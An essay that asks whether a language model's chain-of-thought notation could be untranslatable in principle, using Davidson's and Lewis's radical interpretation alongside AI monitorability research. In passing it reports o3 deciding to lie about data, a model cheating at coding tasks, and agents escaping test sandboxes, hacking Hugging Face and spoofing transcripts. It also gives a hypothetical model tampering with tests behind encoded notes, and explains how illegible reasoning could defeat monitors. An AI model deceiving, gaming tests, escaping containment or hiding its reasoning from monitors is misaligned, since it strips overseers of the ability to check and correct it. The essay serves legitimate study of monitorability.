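# Could a Reasoning System's Own Notation Be Untranslatable in Principle?

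## What would it mean for a model's notation to be untranslatable?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and most of the strongest now write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is usually in ordinary English, but sometimes it drifts into something else. A commenter in *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online discussion of such text, quotes OpenAI's model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* takes the same phrases from work published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. o3 wrote them during a run in which it decided to lie about scientific data.

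That line might belong to a language that outsiders have not yet learned to read, to one that no outsider could ever learn to read, or to no language at all. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes for text of this kind. Some strings may be useless residue from training. Others may help the model without meaning anything, much as a walk helps a person who is stuck on a problem. Such filler would push a stale line of reasoning further into the past and make room for a fresh one. Deleting it would hurt the model's performance, even though it contains nothing to translate.

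The claim that a text is "untranslatable" is interesting only if the text has content. Gibberish can't be translated either, but that is because it has no meaning. Experiments are needed to determine whether o3's odd words have content.

### Why a model writes to itself

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before it gives its answer. A reasoning trace is the record of one chain of thought, as a reader receives it. Andresen explains the purpose of this writing with a multiplication example. Anyone who tries 8,734 × 6,892 in their head can easily get the first partial product, 17,468, but will have forgotten it by the time they work out the next one. Scratch paper solves the problem because they can look back at the number.

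A model has a related difficulty because of how it works. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick each new token, it passes lists of numbers, called activations, up through a fixed stack of layers. Each activation represents the model's internal state at one point in its computation. Later passes can use activations from earlier ones, but information only travels up the stack. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in.

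In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, has to pass any long enough series of dependent steps through its written text at some point. They add that on hard tasks the text must hold information that the model uses, but that people may not be able to understand it. They can imagine tokens with "completely different meanings that we are unable to decode".

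Here, a notation is any system of marks or states, whether words or numbers, that a model uses to carry its reasoning from one step to the next. Two candidates are odd English and neuralese, which is reasoning carried in activations rather than written words.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's wording. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, which gives it a strong habit of writing as people do. Developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes every token of the successful attempts a little more likely. In its pure form, this method grades only the final answer, not the words leading up to it. As 1a3orn points out, if a stammer happens to follow a good step, the update strengthens both. Korbak and colleagues liken the chain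 of thought to the activations in this respect, because training shapes both only through their effect on the answer.

Andresen compares changes in a model's chain of thought to the history of English. Speakers constantly shorten words and put them to new uses, but a change that listeners cannot follow does not survive. Even with that limit, King Alfred's English became unreadable to his descendants over a thousand years. A chain of thought has no listener who must understand it, so the limit does not apply.

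Andresen argues that efficiency would push a model's wording away from ordinary English, because English is wordy and every token costs money. This is plausible for clipped notes but fits the o3 specimen badly, since an efficient code would have no obvious reason to repeat the same word several times in a row, as a commenter in *The unintelligibility is ours* points out. Some participants in that discussion think semantic drift, a gradual change in what a word is used for, is the normal result of rewarding only answers. Others think o3's style was a defect that better training would remove. Korbak and colleagues, writing in 2025, thought models were still inclined enough to use human language that people could understand their chains of thought by default.

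### Who reads the traces

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning to learn what the model is doing and why. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the monitor is usually one advanced model that reviews the actions and reasoning text of another. Andresen describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks. They caught about 60% of its most widespread tricks by reading only the code, and 95% when they also read the chain of thought.

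Traces also matter after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sealed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR's president, Chris Painter, fears that models will start to track their steps in a language of their own, and that an investigator will then find "numbers everywhere" instead of readable reasoning (Eadicicco, 2026, *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, CNN, 17 October).

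METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work. In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecast that models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. It found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought shows.

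Neither of those trends is about strange words, though the problems are easy to confuse. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways for monitoring to fail: the trace omits the information, contains it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still predicts wrongly. Only the second, illegibility, calls for translation. When a model stops writing, there is no text to translate. Painter's numbers fall between these two cases. Activations exist whenever a model runs, and they count as a notation if they carry its reasoning, but somebody has to save them before anyone can try to read them.

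### Four things a reader may want

"Reading" a model's reasoning can mean four different things, and a reader can have any one of them without the others. The reader may want a translation, which puts the same content in our words; a decoding, which uses a key to recover a message, as when someone undoes a cipher; a prediction of the model's behaviour; or an explanation of how its marks and activations lead to its answer.

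Suppose a coding model writes the numerals 17 4 4 9 in its trace shortly before it tampers with the tests that check its work. After processing thousands of these traces, a monitor learns to raise an alarm whenever the numerals appear. The alarm is nearly always right, but the monitor has no explanation of what the numerals mean.

Then an analyst notices that each numeral gives the position of a word near the start of the trace, and reads off "parted vantage vantage marinade". The same key works on every other trace. The decoding is complete, but the analyst still cannot say what the message is about.

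A colleague compares several hundred places where the phrase appears and concludes that it has the same function as the English sentence "nobody will notice if these tests change". This translation doesn't establish whether the phrase causes the tampering. The activations may have fixed the outcome many tokens earlier, with the phrase as a by-product. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by deleting the phrase and checking whether the tampering stops.

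An engineer might instead have first traced, layer by layer, how the numerals raise the probability of tampering, without being able to translate them into English. A correct translation can also be a poor predictor of tampering, since a model may write that nobody would notice and then leave the tests alone.

Much safety work needs only to predict a model's behaviour, so it could still be possible if translation fails. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* aims to give higher scores to monitors that better predict an agent's behaviour, whether they work from its actions, outputs, activations or chain of thought. Andresen similarly argues that a chain of thought can be used to catch misbehaviour without mirroring the model's internal computation, as long as it contains evidence of the misbehaviour.

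This is limited comfort, though. The monitor that learned to react to 17 4 4 9 has no basis for reacting once the model switches to other numerals, whereas someone who knows the vocabulary and how it combines can understand a sentence that has never occurred before. An investigator who arrives after an incident also already knows what the model did and wants to know why.

### Three strengths of "untranslatable"

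The weakest claim is that a notation is untranslatable in practice, meaning that it could be translated, but not with the time, skill or computing power that anyone has. Even plain English can have this problem when there is too much of it. Mark Riedl, who directs a machine learning laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Eadicicco that following the logs of many agents at once could feel like monitoring a thousand people talking out loud. AI summaries and more money may help with that.

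A notation is untranslatable on the evidence when the available evidence is not enough to translate it but more evidence would be. The Hugging Face investigation suggests how this could happen. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation". The transcripts were also not wholly reliable. METR found that agents had successfully spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

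Those transcripts were in language that investigators could follow. Suppose they had been in o3's oddest manner. An investigator who wondered whether "vantage" meant an opportunity or a risk would want to put the model in a new situation and see when it used the word, or else inspect its activations. With the model out of reach neither test is possible, and both readings might fit all 1,300 transcripts. Access to the model might then settle the matter in an afternoon. (It might not, if the rival readings also agree about every new situation, but that would be a stronger claim and would need its own argument.)

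The strongest claim is that a notation is untranslatable in principle, meaning that no interpreter could translate it, however much evidence, time and ability they had. Failed attempts cannot establish this, because each is made by a particular reader with particular records and limited resources, so a shortage of evidence or skill explains the failure just as well. The claim has to rest on an argument about what meaning is, what languages can express or what any computation could recover.

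One successful translation would refute the claim that a given notation is untranslatable, but it may be hard to recognise a success. An outsider with no dictionary has to assume something about the writer, typically that it is mostly right and mostly rational (the principle of charity). This assumption can lead the outsider to a fluent reading of a text that has no content.

### Which English?

Whether a notation can be translated into English also depends on how much we allow English to change. A notation that can't be translated using English's current vocabulary might be translatable if we add new terms, provided that someone can explain them.

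Two of Andresen's examples illustrate the difference, although Andresen uses them to show why vocabularies shift. The Old English word *gesælig*, the ancestor of "silly", meant something like fortunate in a way that suggests God's favour. Modern English has no single word for this, but a short phrase can express it. Quantum physics is much harder to express in the vocabulary of an eight-year-old. Andresen's attempt describes very tiny things doing "weird jumpy stuff", and a longer paraphrase in the same vocabulary seems very unlikely to get the theory across. Eight-year-olds who grow up to be physicists learn new words, supported by years of mathematics and exercises, rather than receiving a translation into the words they had at eight.

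A model's term could be in the same position if it named a pattern in proofs that no mathematician has noticed. English would have no term for the pattern today, but a good textbook could explain it and introduce one. A claim that a notation is untranslatable in principle therefore has to hold even for English extended with new terms. Otherwise it means only that English lacks some words, which nobody disputes.

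Translators can't be allowed to add just any term to English, however, or translation becomes trivial. Someone could add "marinade" and stipulate that it means whatever the model means by it. Every sentence containing the word would then have a perfect translation, but readers would understand those sentences no better than before. A new term counts only if a reader can learn when it applies and what follows from it, and can tell when somebody else has misused it.

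A term might depend on ten thousand distinctions, more than any person could hold in memory at once, so that people could use it only with a computer's help. On the definitions above, that would make the notation untranslatable in practice at most, because the obstacle is the reader's memory and a more capable interpreter would not face it. But even the most capable interpreter would have to learn the term from the model's marks, states and behaviour alone, with no bilingual speaker to teach it.

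## How could an outsider translate a notation without a dictionary?

Philosophers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, named it in a 1973 article, *Radical Interpretation*. The interpreter in his thought experiment has to work out what a speaker means and what the speaker believes, with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of either.

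Thornton explains in *Davidson's Philosophy of Language of the Field Linguist* that Davidson wanted to know what evidence could justify an interpretation, however the interpreter came to think of it, and was not giving advice to linguists. The same distinction matters for a monitor, who may correctly guess what a strange word means without good grounds for the guess.

### From Kurt's sentences to a theory

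In Davidson's example, a man called Kurt utters the words "Es regnet", and a hearer who knows no German concludes that he has said that it is raining. The online exposition *Davidson: Radical Interpretation* stresses that she can't appeal to Kurt's beliefs or intentions to support this conclusion, because those are part of what she is trying to discover. She has only the sounds and the circumstances in which Kurt makes them.

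Davidson also assumes that the interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true. This assumption is fairly modest, since you can often see that somebody firmly accepts a sentence in Hungarian without having any idea what it means.

So the interpreter keeps a record. Kurt accepted "Es regnet" on Saturday at noon, when it was raining around him, and rejected it on Sunday morning, when it was dry. His neighbours follow the same pattern. She then proposes:

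> "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a time *t*, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at *t*.

This is a T-sentence. The left side names a sentence of the speaker's language, and the right side states, in the interpreter's language, the condition under which that sentence is true. Anyone who knows the T-sentence can learn about the weather from what Kurt says.

A list of such pairings would never be long enough because, as Davidson (1967) had already pointed out in *Truth and Meaning*, speakers can produce infinitely many sentences from a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules. The interpreter therefore needs a theory that works on the parts of sentences. One of its rules might be that a sentence of the form "A und B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. Together with T-sentences for "Es regnet" and "Es ist kalt", this rule yields a T-sentence for "Es regnet und es ist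 kalt", which Kurt may never have said. Davidson took this kind of theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had assumed that we know which sentences translate which and used that to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that we understand truth and used it to arrive at translation.

The interpreter works in a rough order, starting with the language's logical words, those that behave like "and", "not" and "all". Her evidence includes sentences that almost everyone accepts almost all the time, since some of these may be truths of logic. She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which speakers accept or reject depending on what is happening around them. She leaves until last the sentences on which speakers disagree, or whose acceptance does not vary regularly with their surroundings.

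A T-sentence can be true without telling an interpreter what the foreign sentence means. For example, "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if grass is green" is true because snow is white and grass is green. But an interpreter who reached it by pairing "Schnee" with grass would wrongly expect Kurt to accept "Das ist Schnee" as true of a lawn. She therefore has to test the theory as a whole, and a wrong prediction about one sentence may force her to change her account of several others.

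### Why belief and meaning come together

Kurt accepts "Es regnet" partly because of what the sentence means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Ellis recounts in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector" of the two. If Kurt accepts the sentence on a dry day, he may have mistaken a sprinkler for rain, or the sentence may not be about rain. The interpreter can keep any translation if she is willing to attribute strange enough beliefs to Kurt. For example, she can translate "Es regnet" as "The sun is shining" if she assumes that Kurt is always wrong about whether the sun is shining.

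The interpreter needs to know what Kurt believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa. Davidson adapted his solution from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. A person's choices depend on both how likely they think an outcome is and how much they want it, and Ramsey showed how to hold one fixed while solving for the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed by applying the principle of charity, which means assuming that Kurt mostly agrees with her about what is going on around them and that his beliefs fit together roughly as hers do.

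The assumption is only a starting point. Eventually some of Kurt's sentences will make him look irrational on any simple translation, and the interpreter then allows that he is wrong about something. Davidson wrote that "Error is what gives belief its point". But he considered charity necessary. He argued that if we cannot find a way to read a creature as largely consistent and right by our own standards, we have no reason to count it as saying anything.

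Simply maximising agreement gives bad results when the speaker and the interpreter have had different information. Suppose a user gives a model a spreadsheet with the wrong exchange rate, and the model's notes contain an unfamiliar term next to that rate. An interpreter who knows the right rate and tries to read the notes as true has a reason to look for some other meaning for the term. It would be more sensible to conclude that the model got a false belief from the spreadsheet, as anyone would have. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from his 1973 article *Reference, Meaning and Belief*, allows for this. Under this principle, the interpreter should assume that others reason as we would in their place, including when their information would have misled us.

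### Lewis's constraints

The philosopher David Lewis built a similar allowance into his own version of the problem. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his inner workings and his history, and asks how those facts fix what he believes, wants and means. He proposes six constraints on an answer:

- **Charity.** Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted given his evidence and training, mistakes included.
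- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** His attitudes to speech should fit a convention, between him and the people he talks to, of uttering only what is true.
- **Generativity.** A finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** What he believes should normally show in what he could be brought to say.
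- **Triangle.** His beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought Davidson's method relied too heavily on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, and then to work out what Karl's words mean.

Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, and said explicitly that he was not describing a real-life task of finding this out. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that with AI systems, finding it out is much closer to a real-life task. Developers can record nearly everything about a model's computation and can find out what it would do under different conditions. Lewis's version therefore fits a model's notation better than Davidson's, in which the interpreter works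 from behaviour alone. However, having a complete record of the numbers in a computation is still far from understanding them.

### Ten traces containing "zum"

Suppose a model does bookkeeping, and the string "zum" appears in ten of its traces. "Zum" is German for "to the", which makes no sense in any of these places. In nine of the ten, the model has just added some figures. It writes something like "418 + 367 + 95 = 880 zum" and then repeats the addition in a different order.

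The reader's first hypothesis is that "zum", written at some point in a trace, is true if and only if the model is about to recheck a sum. Before relying on this, she should look at traces without the word. If the model rechecks every sum anyway, finding a recheck after all nine uses of "zum" doesn't support her hypothesis. But if it rechecks only about one in twenty of the sums not marked with "zum", the pattern is real.

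In the tenth trace, which contains no sum, the model recalls that Denmark's value added tax rate is 25%, writes "zum", and continues without checking anything. In its final answer, it advises the user to confirm the rate.

The reader does better to revise her hypothesis than to put the tenth case down to error. A charitable reading can allow one mistake in ten, so she could suppose that the model was going to recheck something and failed to. But that wouldn't explain why it advised the user, or why there was no sum to recheck. On the new hypothesis, "zum" is true if and only if the step just before it is doubtful. A bookkeeper would redo an addition he doubted, and would warn the client about a remembered tax rate he doubted but couldn't look up. The reader can then make sense of all ten cases without attributing any mistake to the model.

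"Zum" could also mean that the step before it is *wrong*. This fits the model's behaviour equally well, since anyone who thought a total was wrong would also add it up again. The two readings explain the same behaviour by giving "zum" different meanings and the model different beliefs. But if eight of the nine totals were correct, charity would favour "doubtful", because "wrong" would mean the model held eight false beliefs, while "doubtful" would mean it was being sensibly careful, especially if those sums were long ones that a person would also want to check.

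The revision also affects other words. Suppose "tol" appears after each of the nine rechecks. The reader had translated it as "rechecked", but "no longer doubtful" now looks at least as good. To decide between them, she needs a trace in which the second addition gives a different total from the first. The model should then write "tol" straight away if it means "rechecked", but only after finding out which total is right if it means "no longer doubtful". She might then come across "zum 4", followed by a return to line 4 of the working, and add the rule that "zum" followed by a numeral *n* is true if and only if step *n* is doubtful. This rule would let her interpret "zum 7" the first time she sees it.

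This translation still rests on ten traces, and a cautious reader would want hundreds. She would also have to take seriously the possibility that "zum" is meaningless filler that happens to turn up at difficult moments. Hutto and Satne (2018) argue more generally in *Demystifying Davidson* that finding a pattern in someone's utterances, however coherent, is not yet assigning content to them.

### The field linguist and the reader of a model

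A linguist in the field has help that the reader of "zum" lacks. In W. V. Quine's thought experiment, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and both of them can see the rabbit. They are also both human, and Wittgenstein, in a passage that Hopkins quotes, says we rely on the "common behaviour of mankind" to interpret an unknown language. We can recognise people giving orders, or refusing to obey them, before we know their words. Someone reading a model's notes to itself has no shared scene or common human behaviour to help interpret them.

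How much this matters depends on the subject. The "zum" example goes smoothly largely because it uses arithmetic, and the reader can check whether 418, 367 and 95 add up to 880 as well as the model can. If "zum" had appeared only in passages where the model was considering what a user might be thinking, she would have had much less to compare it with.

The linguist also has an informant, who can answer questions and will usually object when the linguist misuses a word. The reader could ask the model in English what "zum" means, and it would probably give a fluent reply. But she has no assurance that whatever produced the reply also governs the use of "zum" in the traces, so she has to test the reply like any other hypothesis. Lewis's truthfulness constraint also helps little here, because it concerns a convention between partners in conversation, and only the model's own later computation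 uses these notes.

But unlike a linguist working with an informant, the reader can restart the model as many times as she likes from the point just after it wrote "zum". In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let a model reason for a while, generated several separate continuations from that point, and measured how similar the model's elicited beliefs were across them. In the same way, the reader could ask the model in each continuation after "zum" for the probability that the total is right, and do the same after unmarked sums. If "zum" means "doubtful", the probabilities should be lower after it. This follows Lewis's preferred order, since she finds out what the model believes from its other behaviour before she translates the word.

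She can also edit the text. Chalmers divides the principles philosophers use to assign content into information principles, which depend on what a state correlates with, and use principles, which depend on what it causes. The ten traces mostly provide evidence of correlation. To test what "zum" causes, she can delete it and see whether the recheck still happens, or insert it after 2 + 2 = 4 and see whether the model now adds again. If neither change has any effect, "zum" might still be a sign of doubt, but it would not be what leads the model from one step of its reasoning to the next.

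The reader can also check a translation against the model's activations. If the internal state that accompanies "zum" also appears when the model writes "I'm not sure about this" in English, the reader has something close to a bilingual dictionary entry. The training history may help too. Thornton mentions that field linguists might reasonably assume a newly found language is related to one they already know. This assumption is very safe for a language model, because it learned to write from human text, and earlier versions may have written "hmm" or "check" where the later one writes "zum".

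A reader with many runs must decide whether to translate the notation of each run or of the model as a whole. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that type. It still counts as storing the number in a defective unit, where it has different effects. By the same reasoning, a run in which "zum" led to nothing sensible would not show that the word meant something else in that run. But it is less clear what the relevant type is for a language model. Further training may change how the model uses the word, and an interpreter who pools traces from before and after the change could end up with a translation that fits neither.

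Someone with only the transcripts has few of these advantages. METR's investigators could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so they would have been worse off than a field linguist if the agents had written in their own notation.

### What if the system holds nothing true?

Davidson's method starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, but it is not obvious that a language model holds anything true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, or can make assertions, in the relevant sense. There is also a practical difficulty, because a sentence in a trace may be a supposition or part of a role the model is playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changes of context easily alter a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat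 a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Smolin and Wilder offer some evidence that the strongest models have something like stable beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and some for a decision. They used a model's answers to one group of questions to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its answers to the other group. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

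This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what these models do, at least on questions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether there is more to having a belief than this usefulness. The interpreter may not need to settle this. Chalmers suggests speaking of generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it believes or wants anything. The reader of "zum" could likewise replace "holds true" with something weaker, such as "relies on in its later steps", and go on as before. If she found nothing that the system relied on under any reading, she should conclude that its marks have no content to translate.

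Davidson himself would probably have resisted this, because he held that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others. Couto (2022) explains his reasons using a dog called Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. We say Fido believes that his owner is home. But if his owner is the President of the United States, nothing Fido does seems to show whether he believes that his owner is home or that the President is home. Having one belief also requires having many related ones, and it is hard to credit a dog with all the beliefs about owners that this would take. Finally, Davidson thought that having beliefs requires understanding the difference between being right and being mistaken, and that only communication can supply that understanding.

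These arguments rest on a view about what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. Any response has a long chain of causes. Davidson held that when two creatures react to the same thing, and to each other's reactions, their words and thoughts are about the cause they share. He called this triangulation. "Zum" has only one user. Its cause might be the step's doubtfulness, the sum's length or some quirk in how the model handles carried digits, and there is no second user whose reactions would pick one out.

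Unlike Fido, language models exchange English with people. Davidson's doubts apply fully only to a system that reasons in its own notation and never produces language that others use, such as a program that outputs only chess moves.

Couto replies that Davidson's arguments prove less than people usually think. In Couto's view, they show that we could never confirm that a creature without language, such as a dog, has thoughts, but not that it has none. If Davidson's arguments do show that the chess program has no thoughts, its notation has nothing in it to translate. But if Couto is right, the program might have thoughts whose content no interpreter could ever establish, which would make its notation untranslatable in principle.

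That "ever" depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Davidson, as Couto notes, thought the study of the brain irrelevant to understanding the mind, so his interpreter only observes Fido from the outside. Someone who could inspect the state that triggers Fido's greeting, and check whether it also occurs when he meets other dogs' owners or other presidents, would have evidence that Davidson left out. An interpreter can run that kind of test on a chess program. A sceptic would need a further argument to show that the program's thoughts could not be identified even with that evidence.

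## Is a language that no one could translate a coherent idea?

On Couto's view, there might be thoughts that no interpreter could ever identify. Davidson (1974), by contrast, argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a language that completely resists translation into ours. If he is right, a model's reasoning traces could not contain a whole language of this kind, because marks that completely resisted translation would not be a language.

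Donald Davidson argued against conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise the world through different systems of concepts, so that what is real in one system may not be real in another. He identified these systems, or conceptual schemes, with languages, and counted languages that can be translated into one another as sharing a single scheme. People with a different scheme would then have a language we can't translate.

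Davidson thought the usual examples undermined themselves, because the writers who gave them explained the supposedly untranslatable ideas in English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language of Arizona contains a metaphysics so foreign that Hopi and English can't "be calibrated", but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution live in different worlds, but he described the older world very well in modern English.

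### The charge of self-refutation

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, called it "totally incoherent" to say that Galileo had notions we can't translate and then describe them at length. Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) accepts that some arguments refute themselves in this way. If I argue that a word has no English translation by explaining in English exactly what it means, my evidence contradicts my conclusion.

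But this applies only to arguments that express the meaning of the untranslatable words in the language that supposedly can't express it. Sankey's example is "impetus", which in an old theory of motion was something inside a thrown body that kept it moving. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that nobody can define this term using the principles of Newton's mechanics. He made the argument in English, a much larger language than either theory's, so it wasn't incoherent.

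Someone can call a model's marks untranslatable without offering English versions of them, by pointing to the marks and saying that nobody could translate them. Putnam's charge doesn't apply to that claim.

Davidson also believed that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. He saw that asserting this without argument would make translatability part of the definition of a language, so he set out to argue for it.

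### Davidson's argument in steps

Davidson didn't number his premises, but the argument has roughly this form. It begins with total failure, where we can't translate any significant range of a language's sentences:

1. If there are untranslatable languages, something other than translatability must make them languages.
2. The available suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
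3. A language can organise only a collection of separate things, and if it sorts the things that we recognise, it must be a language very like ours.
4. To fit all possible evidence is just to be true. A conceptual scheme different from ours would therefore be one that is "largely true but not translatable".
5. We don't understand what truth is, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
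6. So we can't make sense of a wholly untranslatable language.

The argument then turns to partial failure, where we can translate some of a language but not all of it:

7. We can interpret speakers only by assuming that we agree with them about most things (the principle of charity).
8. So we can make sense of a disagreement, or a difference in concepts, only against a background of shared belief.
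9. Where a difference remains, no evidence can force us to locate it in the speakers' concepts rather than in their beliefs.
10. So we could never be in a position to judge that others have concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

### Organising, fitting and truth

The premise about organising (3) depends on a comparison with a closet. People organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and being asked to organise the closet itself without touching its contents would baffle them. A language likewise has to sort things in the world, such as mountains, cabbages or stubbed toes. If a foreign language has one word that covers both cabbages and clouds, we can report this oddity only because we and its speakers both pick out cabbages and clouds.

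Sankey replies that Davidson assumes what he needs to prove, and this objection seems right. We probably have to understand a language to find out how it sorts things, but Davidson takes for granted that understanding it means translating it. Bilingual people don't translate in their heads as they talk, and children learn a first language without another language to translate it into. A linguist could therefore learn a language by immersion, discover that it sorts things in its own way, and still be unable to put its sentences into English.

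The premise that fitting the evidence is the same as being true (4) has a different weakness. Davidson has in mind a fit with all possible evidence, past, present and future. Sankey points out that actual scientific theories never fit all the evidence, and that a false theory can still predict and explain a good deal. The phlogiston theory, on which burning things give off a special substance, was false, but it was a working theory with its own terminology. So a scheme can help its users cope with experience without being largely true. A model's notation might likewise be full of approximations that are strictly false but good enough to get the model to the right answer.

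Davidson's argument depends mostly on the claim that we don't understand truth apart from translation (5). He takes this from Tarski, who required the right-hand side of every T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left. If a German sentence has no English translation, we have nothing to write on the right, so a theory of truth stated in English doesn't specify what it would be for that sentence to be true.

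Sankey finds a tension here, because Davidson admits that translation can fail locally. Suppose German doctors have a word for an illness that English doctors have never noticed. The German sentence saying that Anna has this illness has no English translation yet. But Anna either has the illness or doesn't, so the sentence is already true or false before English borrows the word. We evidently have some idea of truth that applies to sentences we can't yet translate.

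Sankey also imagines a linguist who masters Alien, a language that doesn't translate into English. She notices that Alien has a predicate, "T", that works like "true" in English: speakers can assert that a sentence is T in exactly the circumstances in which they can assert the sentence itself. Sankey sees no reason for her not to conclude that "T" is Alien's word for "true", even though she can't write T-sentences for Alien in English.

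This example is a convincing argument against the claim that truth and translation are inseparable. But Alien is not untranslatable in principle, because the linguist understands it. She could add its words to English one at a time and teach other people when to use them. Sankey objects that changing a language to translate into it is not, strictly speaking, translation. That objection is reasonable if the question is about English as it stands, but a review of the philosopher Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats it as an "easy question" whether some languages are mutually untranslatable because their words express different concepts. A language that was untranslatable in principle would have to be one that no linguist could learn.

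### Saturnian and Plutonian

A language that nobody on Earth can learn might still be learnable by somebody else. Davidson considers a chain in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. Exact translation would preserve a sentence's meaning along the whole chain. But if each translation is only acceptable, the losses could add up until none of the meaning is left.

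Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian is translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but Davidson says we should then wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's words correctly.

Davidson's doubt about the Saturnian seems too quick. If our translation of Saturnian has worked well for years, we have as much reason to trust it when he says "I am translating" as when he says anything else. We could also test him by asking him to have a Plutonian fetch a red stone. If the Plutonian fetches it, we have good evidence that the sounds between them were language. But we would also have learned how to ask for a red stone in Plutonian, and after a hundred successful tests we would have a phrasebook. Plutonian would then no longer be a case of total failure, so the example gives us no way to confirm that it is a wholly untranslatable language.

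Semantic drift could produce a real chain like this one. Each version of a model might be able to read the previous version's notes, even if the hundredth version's notes looked nothing like English. Developers who had kept all hundred versions could run the equivalent of the red stone test on each consecutive pair.

### Partial failure

Davidson illustrates partial failure with boats. A ketch and a yawl are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. You and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch and has made no mistake about the boat.

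You can choose between these explanations because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat and that it has two masts. Davidson thinks the same holds on a larger scale. The more we share with other speakers, the more precisely we can say where we differ from them.

He also claims that no evidence can force us to attribute a difference to concepts rather than beliefs (9). This is plausible, but it doesn't limit how large the difference can be. It might only mean that we can describe a very large difference as one of concepts or one of beliefs. The limit has to come from the premise that interpretation requires agreement on most things (7).

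Sankey thinks that premise is wrong for scientific theories, since many past theories were profoundly mistaken. An interpreter who tried to make a phlogiston chemist's theory come out mostly true would misread it. She does better to rely on what she and the chemist share outside the theory, such as ordinary talk about flames and jars, and to accept that the theory is wrong. Davidson can accept much of this, because he allows for errors that we can explain. But it means that an interpreter and a speaker can agree on most things in one part of a language and on very little in another.

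Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson attacked the wrong notion of a conceptual scheme. In this notion, which Wang calls Quinean, a scheme is a language understood as the sentences its speakers hold true. Two schemes differ when one side accepts many sentences that the other rejects. Wang thinks that in the deepest conflicts in science and medicine, a sentence that is true or false for one side is neither true nor false for the other.

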